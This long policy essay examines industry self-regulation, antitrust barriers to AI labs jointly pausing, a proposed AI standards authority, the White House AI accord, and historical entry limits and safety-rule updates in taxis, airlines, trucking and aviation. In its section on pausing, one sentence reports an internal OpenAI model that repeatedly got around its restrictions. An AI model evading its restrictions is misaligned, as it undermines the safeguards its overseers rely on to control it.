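In 1984 gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The main American chemical trade association responded in 1988 with Responsible Care, a set of environmental and safety codes that all its members had to adopt. At first it did not require outside inspections or expel members that ignored the codes. Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members with non-members in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), using the toxic emissions that factories reported to the government. Companies that polluted more were more likely to join. After the programme began, members improved more slowly than non-members.

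Slower improvement could reflect the kind of company that joined. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for this and still found, in 2013, that membership raised pollution by about 16%. In a companion study, however, they found that membership greatly reduced accidents. Companies may have focused on preventing accidents because the public notices them more: an explosion at one plant embarrasses the whole industry, while a slow decline in emissions attracts little attention. A self-regulating AI industry might likewise do better at preventing spectacular accidents than diffuse harms.

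Nuclear operators had more success. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, a few months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. INPO's teams inspect and grade every American plant about once every two years. INPO shares the grades with the chief executives of the other operators but not with the public, and a company with a bad grade pays more to the industry's insurer. Emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor per year in 1980 to about one by the mid-1990s, though INPO was not the only cause, because the government tightened its own rules over the same period.

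Even INPO needed help from the government. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees describes how INPO criticised the managers of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. Federal regulators closed the plant in 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company's directors a scathing letter, and the company's top executives left. INPO's criticism had much more force once the company knew that it couldn't restart the reactors without satisfying the regulator.

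Credit ratings show what can happen when companies pay for their own evaluation. Moody's began charging bond issuers for ratings in 1970, but Standard & Poor's charged investors until 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), by John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie, compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Moody's ratings were higher while only Moody's charged issuers. Once Standard & Poor's charged issuers too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. Because the bonds were the same, this is unusually good evidence that the source of the money matters.

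The consequences became serious during the American housing boom. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006. More competition between agencies might not have helped, because issuers can choose the most generous evaluator. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found in 2011 that as a third agency, Fitch, gained business, the two older agencies' ratings rose and predicted defaults less well.

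Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid those auditors from a central fund, and had other inspectors repeat some of their work. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013) reports that these auditors were 80% less likely to pass a factory falsely, and that the factories then polluted less. Anthropic's June framework suggests pooled funding and random assignment for AI evaluators, so at least one of the three founders has endorsed most of this remedy.

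In these cases, industry oversight worked better when an outsider could punish poor performers and when companies did not choose their own inspectors. INPO also had an advantage that AI companies lack, because most nuclear operators were regional monopolies when they founded it. They could share secrets without losing customers and had no newcomers to keep out. But AI developers share the operators' strongest motive for caution, which is that the government might shut them all down after one serious accident.

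### Whether competitors may agree to slow down

The case for a joint body is strongest if competition stops companies from being careful on their own. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that the length of the software tasks AI can complete doubles about every four months. If a company stopped for three months while its competitors carried on, they would improve by a factor of

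2^(3/4) ≈ 1.7

and the company would return with models that could handle tasks only about 60% as long as theirs. It would lose customers, and the world would be little safer, because the other models would still exist. In 2023 tens of thousands of people signed an open letter asking every laboratory to pause for six months, and none did.

This argument can be overstated, because companies do sometimes pause alone, at least over a specific fault in a model they haven't released. In July 2026, OpenAI stopped deploying an internal model that kept getting around its restrictions while it built new safeguards. A long halt to all frontier development would be a much bigger sacrifice.

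In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei asked for a narrow waiver of antitrust law so that companies could coordinate on safety. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Hassabis all supported Amodei's 12 September call for a slowdown. A bill by Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, addresses the antitrust problem.

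Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harms. But some agreements are illegal "per se", which means that the court won't listen to excuses. Agreements to limit output usually fall into this group, and a joint pause looks like one. Felstead distinguishes three versions:

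- Each company decides for itself whether to pause, perhaps under public pressure. This carries little legal risk because there is no agreement.
- Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, whose test results trigger pauses. This is easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product.
- The companies promise one another to pause. This carries the most risk, and the notifications and penalties that would make the promise credible would also help to prove that an illegal agreement existed.

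Safety might not be a defence even under the rule of reason. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court reasoned that Congress had already chosen competition. A judge might treat a catastrophic risk to outsiders differently, but a company that guessed wrong could owe triple damages.

Companies can more safely lobby together for a compulsory pause, since antitrust law generally protects joint petitions to the government. They can also safely obey a law that requires a pause. Government supervision also reduces the antitrust risk. In 1975 the Supreme Court held that the stock exchange's fixed commissions were exempt from antitrust law because the SEC had authority over them. The three AI companies can no longer make this argument because they lost their federal supervisor.

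A waiver could therefore be useful, but if only the leading companies paused, Chinese and open-weight developers would catch up. That risk would give the leaders a reason to ask the government to bind their followers too, and a temporary agreement among three companies could become a restriction on everyone else.

### Who would define the rules

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, called the plan "a cartel by any other name" on 13 September. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to a few dominant companies writing them for the whole world and deciding how fast the technology advances.

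Gomez compares the plan to the way the SEC designated credit rating agencies. In 1975 the SEC designated three agencies whose ratings counted under its rules, but it didn't publish criteria for others to meet. By 2000 it had admitted four more, but mergers had brought the number back to three. The comparison is still fair, because applicants didn't know what they had to prove. Congress didn't set up an open registration process until 2006.

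Cohere's second precedent is the temporary exemption from competition law that European carmakers obtained in 1985. They obtained it by arguing that cars were so complex and dangerous that manufacturers needed control over who sold and repaired them. The European Commission renewed the exemption in 1995, and the carmakers kept much of their advantage for 17 years, until the Commission replaced the exemption in 2002 with a version that gave independent garages better access to technical information.

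The objection only partly applies to Hassabis's plan. Models below the threshold would be exempt, and Cohere sells mostly to banks, telecommunications companies and governments, which don't always need the most capable model. But Hassabis also writes that being a "Frontier Lab" would bring "significant prestige". If a bank came to see the authority's approval as a sign of safety, a smaller developer might have to seek that approval even though no law required it, and pass tests that its largest competitors had written. According to 李, some people in the industry also fear that the authority could become a barrier to entry.

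Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, who have experience in intelligence, technical standards and digital policy, accept that a body modelled on FINRA could work. They list five questions that its designers have to settle:

- **Independence:** can it judge the companies that pay for it?
- **National security:** who may see its findings, some of which would help an enemy, and how will it protect them from spies?
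- **Legitimacy:** will allied governments and the public trust it?
- **Access and talent:** can it examine models without each company's permission, and can it hire people who know how?
- **Measurement:** do its tests measure danger reliably?

Their main remedy is to divide the funding and the work. Funders outside the AI industry would pay for defining "safe", AI companies would pay for shared testing equipment, and public-interest institutions would carry out the evaluations. This would remove most of the conflict of interest that the credit agencies had. Somebody would have to find the outside funders, though, and a frontier testing programme could cost a great deal.

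Nguyen and colleagues also want the body to certify a company's processes and continuous monitoring instead of one model at one moment. This makes sense when models change so often, but it might make the body's standards harder to revise, because management systems are probably harder to replace than tests. Nguyen and colleagues don't discuss this drawback.

### The White House accord

The government returned within days of the news that the companies would go ahead alone. Trump signed an accord with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic on 29 September. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, reported that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission would lead the task force responsible for the accord. The task force had adopted a charter by mid-October, according to Gold (2026) in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*.

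On 3 December the task force and the companies agreed on the first deadlines. By 31 December, each company must hire an outside auditor and form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). Standards for internal controls and reviews by company boards are due in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The minimum standards are due by 31 January 2027. Companies face no penalty for missing these dates, and Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding".

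The deadlines are awkward because companies will hire their auditors a month before they have to agree on the minimum controls that an auditor might check. Each company will also choose and pay its own auditor, as bond issuers do with credit agencies, and there is no body like INPO's insurer or the nuclear regulator to penalize a company for a bad result. But the accord has a broader membership than the three-company plan, because it includes Meta and Nvidia. If the authority used the accord's standards as a starting point for its own, the three founders would have less control over them.

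The Federal Trade Commission also enforces antitrust law, so its chairman's part in the accord may reassure companies that want to work together on safety. But as Felstead points out, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs don't have to follow federal enforcement decisions.

### The charter terms that matter most to competitors

The authority has not published a charter. Older disputes over industry bodies suggest which of its terms could do competitors the most harm.

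Members of an industry association can use their votes to block a new technology. In 1980 a fire-safety association was about to approve wider use in buildings of plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires. Many American states and cities copied the association's code into law. Makers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join the association and attend its annual meeting, where the proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that antitrust law could apply to the steel makers' conduct. If three founders held most of the seats on an AI authority, they could block an open-weight developer's safety method without recruiting anyone.

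Members can also vote down revisions. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, one of the organizations Google would model an AI regulator on, writes reliability standards for the electricity industry under the supervision of a federal commission. In 2010 the commission found that an industry vote could stop the corporation from carrying out an order to improve a standard, and told the corporation to change its rules. An AI authority without a supervisor would need its own solution, such as letting independent directors adopt a revision that the companies oppose.

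Fees can exclude small members even when the votes are fair. If six companies split a $300 million budget equally, each pays $50 million. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion and about 8% for one that earns $600 million. Fees in proportion to revenue would solve that problem but make the authority depend on its largest members. Those members would have less leverage if they had to commit the money for several years and could not withdraw it after an unwelcome decision.

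Google's proposed membership is fairly safe for competitors because any company that develops a frontier model would join. It would be riskier if existing members could vote on applicants, or if members had to accept conditions that open-weight developers can't meet, such as a promise to recall their models.

A company that fails a test or can't join needs someone outside the authority to hear its appeal. In the 1950s the New York Stock Exchange ordered its members to disconnect their private telephone lines to Harold Silver, a securities dealer in Dallas, and refused to explain why. The Supreme Court decided in 1963 that the exchange had broken antitrust law, mainly because it had given Silver no notice or hearing. An AI developer that waited years for such a judgment would miss several generations of models, so an appeal would need to finish within days or weeks.

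Control of the tests may be the most valuable power. In the early 1970s an employee of the leading maker of boiler safety switches, who sat on an engineering society's committee, helped to arrange an official letter implying that a competitor's switch was unsafe. The company's salespeople showed the letter to customers, and in 1982 the Supreme Court held the society liable. An AI company could gain an advantage just by helping to write a test, because it would know what the test contains and could train its models to pass. A competitor would first see the test when its own model took it. Hassabis expects the body to eventually write its own secret tests, but the founders would help with the early ones.

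Congress already has a partial template for these terms. A 2004 law protects standards organisations from triple damages if they notify the government and their procedures include openness, a balance of interests, due process, appeals and consensus. The law does not extend this protection to the companies that take part. If Congress grants AI developers the waiver Amodei wants, it could require the same procedures and set an expiry date.

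## How entry limits in taxis, airlines and trucking lasted and ended

In 1937 New York's aldermen capped the number of taxi licences, known as medallions, because they believed that too many taxis were crowding the streets and keeping drivers poor. Congress restricted entry into trucking in 1935 and into airlines in 1938. The Depression had prompted all these limits and ended within a few years, but the limits lasted for at least four decades. Established firms defended them for most of that time and eventually lost.

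### Why later owners defend a privilege

The economist Gordon Tullock (1975), in *The Transitional Gains Trap*, explained how a privilege can survive even when it no longer makes its holders unusually rich. Suppose a city gives a taxi driver a free permit, and the limit on permits lets the driver earn $50,000 a year more than the same work would otherwise bring in. If investors expect the extra income to last for ever and want a 5% return, the permit is worth

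P = R/r = $50,000/0.05 = $1,000,000

where R is the extra income and r is the discount rate. The first driver sells the permit for $1 million and retires. The buyer gets $50,000 a year on an outlay of $1 million, which is the same 5% that the money could have earned elsewhere. Passengers still pay higher fares, but the person who profited from the limit has left the industry. If the city then repeals the limit, the buyer loses $1 million, and a buyer who borrowed $800,000 of it still owes the bank.

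Tullock called this the transitional gains trap. Current permit holders are not getting rich, but they will defend their permits as fiercely as they would their savings. *No transitional gains traps* (2012) gives Canadian dairy quotas and scarce liquor licences as other examples.

The economist Donald Wittman found the trap puzzling because an inefficient limit costs passengers more than it brings permit holders, so passengers should be able to buy the holders out. If the limit costs passengers $60,000 a year for each permit and brings the holder $50,000, the city could repeal the limit, collect $50,000 a year from passengers to compensate the holder, and leave passengers $10,000 a year better off. But passengers are a large, unorganised group, and taxpayers may resent paying people to give up a monopoly.

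Gradual repeal is cheaper for the public. Adam Smith wanted governments to remove trade protections "slowly, gradually, and after a very long warning" (quoted in AdamSmithWorks' *Avoid Traps with Adam Smith and Gordon Tullock*, 2023). If the city gave ten years' notice, the permit in the example would still be worth ten years of extra income, or about $386,000, so the holder would lose about $614,000 instead of $1 million. People do buy assets that are certain to depreciate, though Kay (2004) asks who would in *Nobody wins when there are too few taxis*. They pay less for them, so most of the loss falls on whoever holds the permit when the city announces the change.

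Dublin's authorities tried another method, which Kay calls ingenious. They gave new licences to the established operators, who could sell them to newcomers to recover part of their losses. An Irish court struck down a scheme of this kind in October 2000. The government then licensed any qualified driver with a suitable car, and the number of taxis in Dublin roughly tripled in about two years. Established owners got small hardship payments at most.

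### New York's medallions

New York had 11,787 active medallions in the 1940s and the same number in 1996, according to the Taxi Medallion Task Force (2020), which the city set up to study the collapse in their value. Mayor Ed Koch tried to issue more in 1985 and failed. Medallion prices rose for most of that time and kept rising until 2014.

| Date | Price of one medallion |
|---|---|
| After the Second World War | $2,500 |
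| 1961 | $21,000 to $23,000 |
| 1985 | $100,000 |
| February 2014, individual owners | $863,742 on average |
| March 2014, companies | $1,164,378 on average |
| November 2019 | $164,518 on average |
| February 2025 | $90,000 to $200,000 |
| October 2026 | About $100,000 |

The prices up to 2019 come from the task force. The 2025 range comes from the regulator's testimony in citymeetings.nyc's *Current medallion values and TLC's role in the market* (2025), and the latest price comes from *NYC's taxi union teams with Uber, hedge fund to demand healthcare* (Nessen and Khalifeh, 2026).

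These prices fit Tullock's theory only roughly. Someone who paid $100,000 in 1985 and sold at the average price for individual owners in early 2014 gained almost 8% a year on the price alone, plus the income from the taxi, which is better than a normal return. Someone who bought in 2014 lost more than 80% in under six years. Buyers earn a normal return only if they correctly predict how much the privilege will earn, and New York's buyers predicted wrongly for long periods.

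The 2014 price also reflected more than the value of the privilege. The task force names speculation and risky lending among the causes of the crisis. Mohammed Hoque, a driver in Queens, reportedly bought a medallion that year on an income of about $30,000, with a loan that required $1.7 million in payments. The city also profited from high prices. According to BNN Bloomberg's *NYC gives $225,000 in debt relief to struggling taxi drivers*, the city took in about $850 million from selling 1,000 medallions between 2004 and 2014, and promoted them as solid investments.

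The limit was never repealed, but Uber, Lyft and two smaller companies avoided it. They entered the city between about 2012 and 2016 and registered most of their vehicles as "black cars", an existing category for pre-booked trips that had no cap. Medallion owners had the exclusive right to pick up passengers who hailed a taxi on the street in most of Manhattan, but people with smartphones no longer needed to hail one. Medallion taxi trips fell from 485,000 a day in 2014 to 296,000 by early 2018, when the app companies made 600,000 a day. According to the Taxi Medallion Task Force, a medallion taxi's average daily fares fell by 52%, to $225, between September 2013 and September 2019.

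City officials mostly tried to slow the growth in app cars. In 2015 the mayor and the council tried and failed to cap their number, when there were roughly 60,000 app cars and other pre-booked vehicles. In 2018, when that total had nearly doubled, they stopped issuing new licences for a year, and the regulator later extended the freeze. The officials wanted to relieve traffic and protect drivers' incomes, which were also the aims of the 1937 cap.

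More than 950 medallion owners had filed for bankruptcy by 2020. *'I Don't See No Future'* (New York Focus, 2024) reports that the city eventually spent about $100 million to persuade lenders to cancel nearly $400 million of debt. This resembles the compensation that Wittman's argument calls for, but it came years after the losses. *Fare hikes on yellow taxi cabs could keep drivers out of poverty* (Khalifeh, 2026) reports that the average yellow cab driver still takes home only $40,000 to $58,000 a year before tax, and that most drivers lease their taxis because they can't afford a car and a medallion. One investment firm now owns more than 2,000 medallions.

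### Airlines under the Civil Aeronautics Board

From 1938, an American airline needed a certificate from the Civil Aeronautics Board for each interstate route. It had to show that "public convenience and necessity" required the new service, and airlines already on the route could oppose the application at a hearing. The Board also controlled fares.

The Board let small airlines into minor markets but kept newcomers out of major ones. Heritage Foundation's *Airline Deregulation*, written while the system was still in force, counts 86 new airlines since 1938. None received the "trunk" certificate needed to fly major interstate routes, although 79 had applied since 1950 and traffic had grown more than 240-fold. In 1967 World Airways, a charter company, asked to fly between New York and California at a very low fare. The Board took no action for more than six years, then dismissed the application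 because its information was out of date.

The Board had no authority over flights within a single state. In California and Texas, state regulators rarely stood in the way of a lower fare, and local airlines such as Pacific Southwest and Southwest charged much less than the national ones. A Senate subcommittee compared routes of similar length in 1975:

| Route | Miles | Regulator | One-way fare |
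|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles to San Francisco | 338 | California | $18.75 |
| Chicago to Minneapolis | 339 | The Board | $38.89 |
| Dallas to Houston | 239 | Texas | $23.15, or $13.89 on evenings and weekends |
| Las Vegas to Los Angeles | 236 | The Board | $28.70 |

The national airlines replied that California had better weather and busier routes, and that local airlines didn't have to serve small towns or handle connecting passengers. Some of this was true, but Boston to New York, a busy route under the Board, was still expensive for its length. The main difference was that Californian planes had more seats and filled more of them. Airlines that could not compete on price added flights instead, so their planes flew little more than half full, and passengers paid for the empty seats.

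The economist Theodore Keeler estimated what airline fares on busy interstate routes would have been with less regulation. The GAO, Congress's audit agency, found his assumptions and methods generally valid and used them, with some changes, to make its own estimates for 1969 to 1974. It concluded that travellers could have saved more than $1 billion a year.

### How the airline limits ended

Economists had published comparisons with California since 1965, but the law had not changed. Senator Edward Kennedy made the comparison politically useful in early 1975 by holding hearings, which Stephen Breyer, later a Supreme Court justice, organised. Board officials and airline executives had to explain in public why a flight from Boston to Washington cost more than twice as much as one from Los Angeles to San Francisco. The hearings also revealed that the Board had refused for several years to consider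 major new routes, a policy it had not announced.

President Ford proposed a cautious bill in October 1975, but Congress did not pass it. According to a White House summary in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library (1975), the bill would have allowed price competition within set limits, ended existing route restrictions within five years, and only then allowed limited entry into new markets.

The Board then began to change its own policy. President Carter made the economist Alfred Kahn its chairman in June 1977. Kahn approved deep discounts and in 1978 let airlines make large fare cuts without prior approval. On some routes the Board began to license every qualified applicant instead of choosing one. Traffic and profits rose in 1978, which made it harder for airlines to argue that competition would ruin them.

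The airlines also no longer agreed about regulation. United, the largest, wanted it to end because the Board had long refused it new routes. Pan Am flew mainly abroad and wanted to enter the domestic market. American, Delta, Eastern and TWA defended the existing system, but their case weakened once Kahn's Board was dismantling that system. Some of them came to prefer a law with fixed dates to a regulator whose next decision they could not predict.

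The Airline Deregulation Act of October 1978 ended control of routes at the end of 1981 and of fares a year later, and closed the Civil Aeronautics Board at the end of 1984. It guaranteed subsidised flights to small towns for ten years, which reduced opposition from their representatives. The Act left safety rules in place, and fatal accidents per flight continued to fall.

Fares per mile fell relative to other prices after 1978, but they had also been falling before then because jets were cheaper to run than propeller planes. Steven Morrison and Clifford Winston tried to allow for this in *The Evolution of the Airline Industry* (1995), and estimated that fares were about 22% lower than they would have been under continued regulation. Dozens of new airlines started, but most failed, as did several incumbents. Of the eleven large airlines that flew in 1978, only American, Delta and United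 survive.

The airline industry later became concentrated again. After several waves of mergers, four airlines carried about 80% of domestic passengers by the mid-2010s. The government had also left one entry limit in place, a cap dating from 1969 on take-offs and landings at a few crowded airports. Existing airlines held most of the take-off and landing rights, called slots, without having paid for them, and from 1986 the government let airlines buy and sell them. A newcomer could now choose any route, but to use one of those airports at a busy hour it might have to buy a slot from a competitor.

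### Trucking rights that lost their value

Safety was part of the case for limiting entry into trucking. According to the GAO, federal investigators found between 1926 and 1932 that anyone could become a trucker, and that many of the thousands who did were poorly trained and financially irresponsible. Kafoglis writes in *A Paradox of Regulated Trucking* that policymakers also accepted complaints about badly maintained trucks and long driving hours. Railways and large trucking firms, which were losing business to the newcomers, supported the law limiting entry.

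The Motor Carrier Act of 1935 gave existing truckers operating rights automatically. A newcomer needed a certificate from the Interstate Commerce Commission that specified which goods it could carry and on which routes, and existing truckers could object. Kafoglis explains why entry was harder than the approval rate cited by the Commission, more than 80%, suggested. Most approvals were narrow, such as permission to serve one new factory. The Commission seldom approved a firm that wanted to compete directly with an existing trucker, because the competition would injure that trucker, so lawyers probably told many such firms not to apply.

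Truckers therefore bought rights from one another. In 1974 their trade association put the usual price at 15% to 20% of the annual revenue from the rights. Associated Transport valued its rights at $976,000 in its accounts and sold them at auction in 1976 for $20.6 million. Kafoglis also examined 43 sales of rights alone between 1967 and 1971. The sellers had paid $776,800 in total and received $3,844,100 after an average of ten years, a gain of about 13% a year after inflation.

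That gain is larger than Tullock's theory predicts for people who bought a privilege from someone else. The sample is small and includes only rights that were sold. Buyers also paid partly for more efficient routes, not just for protection from competitors. Factories and towns had moved since the Commission drew up the routes, so the right certificate could save a trucker a detour or an empty return journey. But certificates had this extra value only because the Commission fixed routes in such detail.

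Trucking also allowed a comparison between regulated and unregulated service. The 1935 law exempted farm products, and when courts in the 1950s extended the exemption to fresh poultry, the cost of carrying it fell by about a third. Trucking companies and the Teamsters, the drivers' union, still opposed reform almost unanimously. Manufacturers and retailers that paid the freight bills supported it, and they could afford their own lobbyists.

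Officials again acted before Congress did. Carter's appointees to the Interstate Commerce Commission made certificates easier to get, and the commission planned reforms in 12 parts of the trucking industry, partly to build a public record that would help Congress write a law. The Motor Carrier Act of July 1980 then shifted the burden of proof. A qualified applicant had to show only that its service would be useful, and objectors had to prove that it would be against the public interest.

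Rights that had cost millions became almost worthless, because the Commission now gave similar ones to nearly anyone who qualified. Companies had to write off the whole amount under accounting rules. They received no direct compensation, but from 1981 they could deduct what they had paid from their taxable income over five years. At the 46% tax rate of the time, a company that had paid $1 million could save $460,000 in tax if it had enough profit to use the full deduction.

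The number of licensed carriers more than doubled in the following decade, from fewer than 20,000 to more than 40,000. Rates for full truckloads fell by about 25% after inflation between 1977 and 1982, partly because of a recession. Nancy Rose found in 1987 that the wage advantage of unionised drivers had shrunk from about 50% to less than 30%. Deaths in truck crashes per mile driven fell during the 1980s, but so did deaths in car crashes. The decline therefore doesn't show that open entry made trucking safer, though it is evidence against the old fear that open entry would make the roads much more dangerous.

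### What broke the limits

| Condition | New York taxis | Airlines | Trucking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible unregulated comparison | Only once app cars arrived | California and Texas | Farm products |
| Divided industry | No | Yes | Hardly |
| Officials willing to act | No | Yes | Yes |
| New technology | Smartphone apps | Not decisive | No |
| Organised customers | No | A few | Manufacturers and retailers |

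No single condition holds in all three cases without qualification. Willing officials seem to have mattered most where Congress changed the law. Martha Derthick and Paul Quirk's *The Politics of Deregulation* (1985) similarly gives much of the credit to regulators who acted before Congress did. A regulator can remove much of a privilege's value by interpreting its existing powers more generously, which leaves incumbents with less reason to fight. In New York, officials were unwilling to do this, and technology reduced the value of the taxi privilege instead.

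All of these limits ended, so they can't show how often the same conditions fail to end one. Canada's dairy quotas date from the early 1970s and were still in force in 2025, although Canadians near the border can see that American milk is cheaper. Seeing lower prices elsewhere is evidently not enough to end a limit if farmers are united and no government wants to confront them.

Congress passed the airline and trucking reforms in peacetime, shortly before Olson's 1982 book appeared. Olson thought such privileges ended mainly through upheaval, but these reforms support the peaceful remedies he also proposed. However, the limits lasted 40 years in airlines, 45 in trucking and about 75 in New York taxis, while a safety test for AI models could be out of date within a year.

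The AI industry is already divided, and businesses that use cheap open-weight models are customers with money to lobby. A convincing comparison would be harder to find than it was for airlines, where anyone could compare two fares. To show that a safety rule is useless, a critic has to show that disasters would be no more likely without it. Such disasters are rare, and an incumbent could always say that the rule had prevented one.

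### Which AI assets could become medallions

A privilege creates the trap when a rule makes it scarce, people expect it to last, and someone pays for it. Few AI assets meet all three conditions as of December 2026.

| Asset | Does it exist? | What would make it scarce |
|---|---|---|
| Licence to release advanced models | No, though the MONITOR Act would require approval | A cap on numbers, or long delays for newcomers |
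| Certificate of compliance with a standard | Yes for general AI management, not for frontier models from the planned Standards Authority | Tests that only its founders can pass |
| Approval to audit frontier developers | Not yet from the planned authority | Too few approved auditors |
| Audit contract | Six companies must hire auditors by 31 December | Mandatory audits and few auditors |

A licence is the closest match to a taxi medallion, but it would work like one only if the government limited the number of licences or made them very slow to obtain. Lawmakers should be wary of any clause that automatically licenses today's developers, as the 1935 law did for truckers. Forbidding developers to sell their licences would not prevent the trap, because investors could buy the whole company. If a licence added $1 billion a year to a developer's profits, its share price would rise, and new shareholders,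 including employees, would have paid for a privilege they did not create.

How much investors would pay for the privilege depends on how long they expect it to last. At a 5% discount rate, $1 billion a year forever is worth $20 billion. If investors expected it to last only three years and wanted a 20% return because AI is so risky, it would be worth about $2.1 billion. Approval of a single model would be worth even less, since a better model usually replaces it within months. Rapid change therefore gives some protection against the trap, as long as the privilege belongs to a model and not to a company.

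Certificates are less likely to entrench established companies if everyone who meets the standard can get one. Tullock (1986), in *Transitional Gains and Transfers*, makes a similar point about university degrees. The first graduates of a new state university profited because few people had degrees, but the advantage disappeared as more students enrolled. A company with one of the first AI safety certificates might likewise win some customers for a year or two.

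Audit requirements could also protect auditors from competition. If Illinois's audits begin in 2028 and only three firms are qualified to do them, those firms could charge high fees, and investors would pay more to own one. The owners would then have a reason to oppose a cheaper or better way of checking models, even if every AI developer wanted it.

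## How safety rules for aircraft, medicines, ozone and reactors have been updated

The Civil Aeronautics Board kept new airlines off major American routes for forty years, but airline safety rules kept changing during that time. A crash could lead to a new requirement within weeks. Regulators of medicines, ozone-depleting chemicals and nuclear reactors have also had to revise their rules as knowledge changed, with very different results.

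### Aircraft: crashes, near misses and binding directives

Three American agencies share the work of aviation safety. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies designs and writes the rules. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and recommends changes, but can't order them. NASA, which is not a regulator, collects confidential reports of mistakes and near misses.

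The investigators used to be less independent. In 1972 a cargo door blew off a DC-10 over Ontario. The board, then part of the Department of Transportation, recommended design changes, but the FAA settled for informal assurances from the manufacturer. In March 1974 the same weakness brought down another DC-10 near Paris, killing all 346 people on board. *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010) describes subsequent accusations that the manufacturer, the FAA and the White House had resisted the board's advice. A 1975 law made the board independent. FAA staff still help with some investigations, but the board excludes them when it decides the probable cause.

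By 2010 the US National Transportation Safety Board had made more than 10,000 recommendations across all forms of transport, and the responsible authorities had carried out over 80% of them. Expensive recommendations can take much longer to carry out. After a fuel tank exploded on TWA Flight 800 in 1996, the board asked for systems to keep the vapour in fuel tanks from igniting. Airlines objected to the cost, and the Federal Aviation Administration did not require such systems until 2008, after its own engineers had devised a cheaper one.

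NASA's reporting system was also set up after a crash. In December 1974 a TWA jet hit a Virginia mountain while approaching to land. A United crew had nearly made the same mistake six weeks earlier, but only United's pilots had received a warning. NASA has run the system since 1976 because pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the FAA, which could suspend their licences. NASA removes names from the reports, and the FAA normally waives penalties for accidental violations that pilots report within ten days. Pilots and others have filed more than two million reports.

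When the FAA finds an unsafe condition that probably affects other aircraft of the same design, it issues an airworthiness directive. Nobody may legally fly an affected aircraft without complying. In an emergency the FAA can skip public comment and act within days.

Design rules for new aircraft change more slowly. The rules for small aircraft used to prescribe details that suited older technology, so owners of factory-built planes often couldn't install cheap modern instruments that hobbyists used in home-built ones. A 2009 study by the FAA and industry recommended an overhaul. In 2013 Congress told the FAA to complete it by December 2015, and the FAA finished a year late. The new rules state what an aircraft must achieve, and manufacturers can comply by following private technical standards that the FAA has accepted. A committee can now update a standard without waiting for a new regulation,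 although the FAA still has to accept the new version. Established manufacturers supported the change because the old rules raised their costs too.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA has long authorised manufacturers' employees to check designs on its behalf. In 2019 its acting head told Congress that doing all the work itself would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. But on the 737 MAX, this arrangement let Boeing control much of what the FAA knew.

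Boeing had added software called MCAS, which pushed the plane's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was pointing too steeply upwards. The first version could move the horizontal tail by 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing later raised the limit to 2.5 degrees but did not make sure all the relevant FAA officials knew. It also persuaded the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Boeing had a commercial reason to make the MAX seem familiar, since it had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if the FAA required simulator training.

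On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor set off the flight-control software MCAS on a Lion Air 737 MAX in Indonesia, and the plane crashed, killing 189 people. Nine days later the FAA issued an emergency directive that told pilots how to respond but did not mention MCAS. That November an American captain complained in a report to NASA that the flight manual was inadequate. In December the FAA's own analysts estimated that the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing did not fix it. The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed and killed 157 people. China grounded the MAX on 11 March, and the United States did so on 13 March.

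Pilots and the FAA's own analysts quickly provided the information needed for a revision, but the agency did not act on it firmly enough. Independent investigators can't prevent that kind of failure without the power to ground an aircraft.

Boeing also benefited from rules that are less strict for old designs than for new ones. It certified the MAX as a variant of a 1967 plane, and the FAA excused it from part of a newer standard for cockpit alerts after Boeing estimated that full compliance would cost more than $10 billion. A competitor with a new design would have had to meet all of that standard.

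In 2020 Congress barred the FAA from certifying airliners without a modern alerting system after December 2022. Two later versions of Boeing's 737 MAX were still awaiting certification as the deadline neared. Boeing lobbied for relief, and Congress lifted the deadline on condition that the company add two smaller safety improvements to the MAX fleet. Boeing argued that pilots who switch between versions are safer with the same alerts in each, which is plausible. Even so, this episode comes closest to incumbent lock-in of any in these four fields, because an established company used lobbying to escape an updated safety rule that a newcomer would have to follow.

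### A drug law that expires every five years

The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 lets the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charge companies that apply for approval of a new drug. In return, the agency commits to deadlines, such as ten months for a standard review. The law has a sunset clause, meaning it ends on a set date unless Congress renews it. Congress has renewed it six times, and the current version expires on 30 September 2027.

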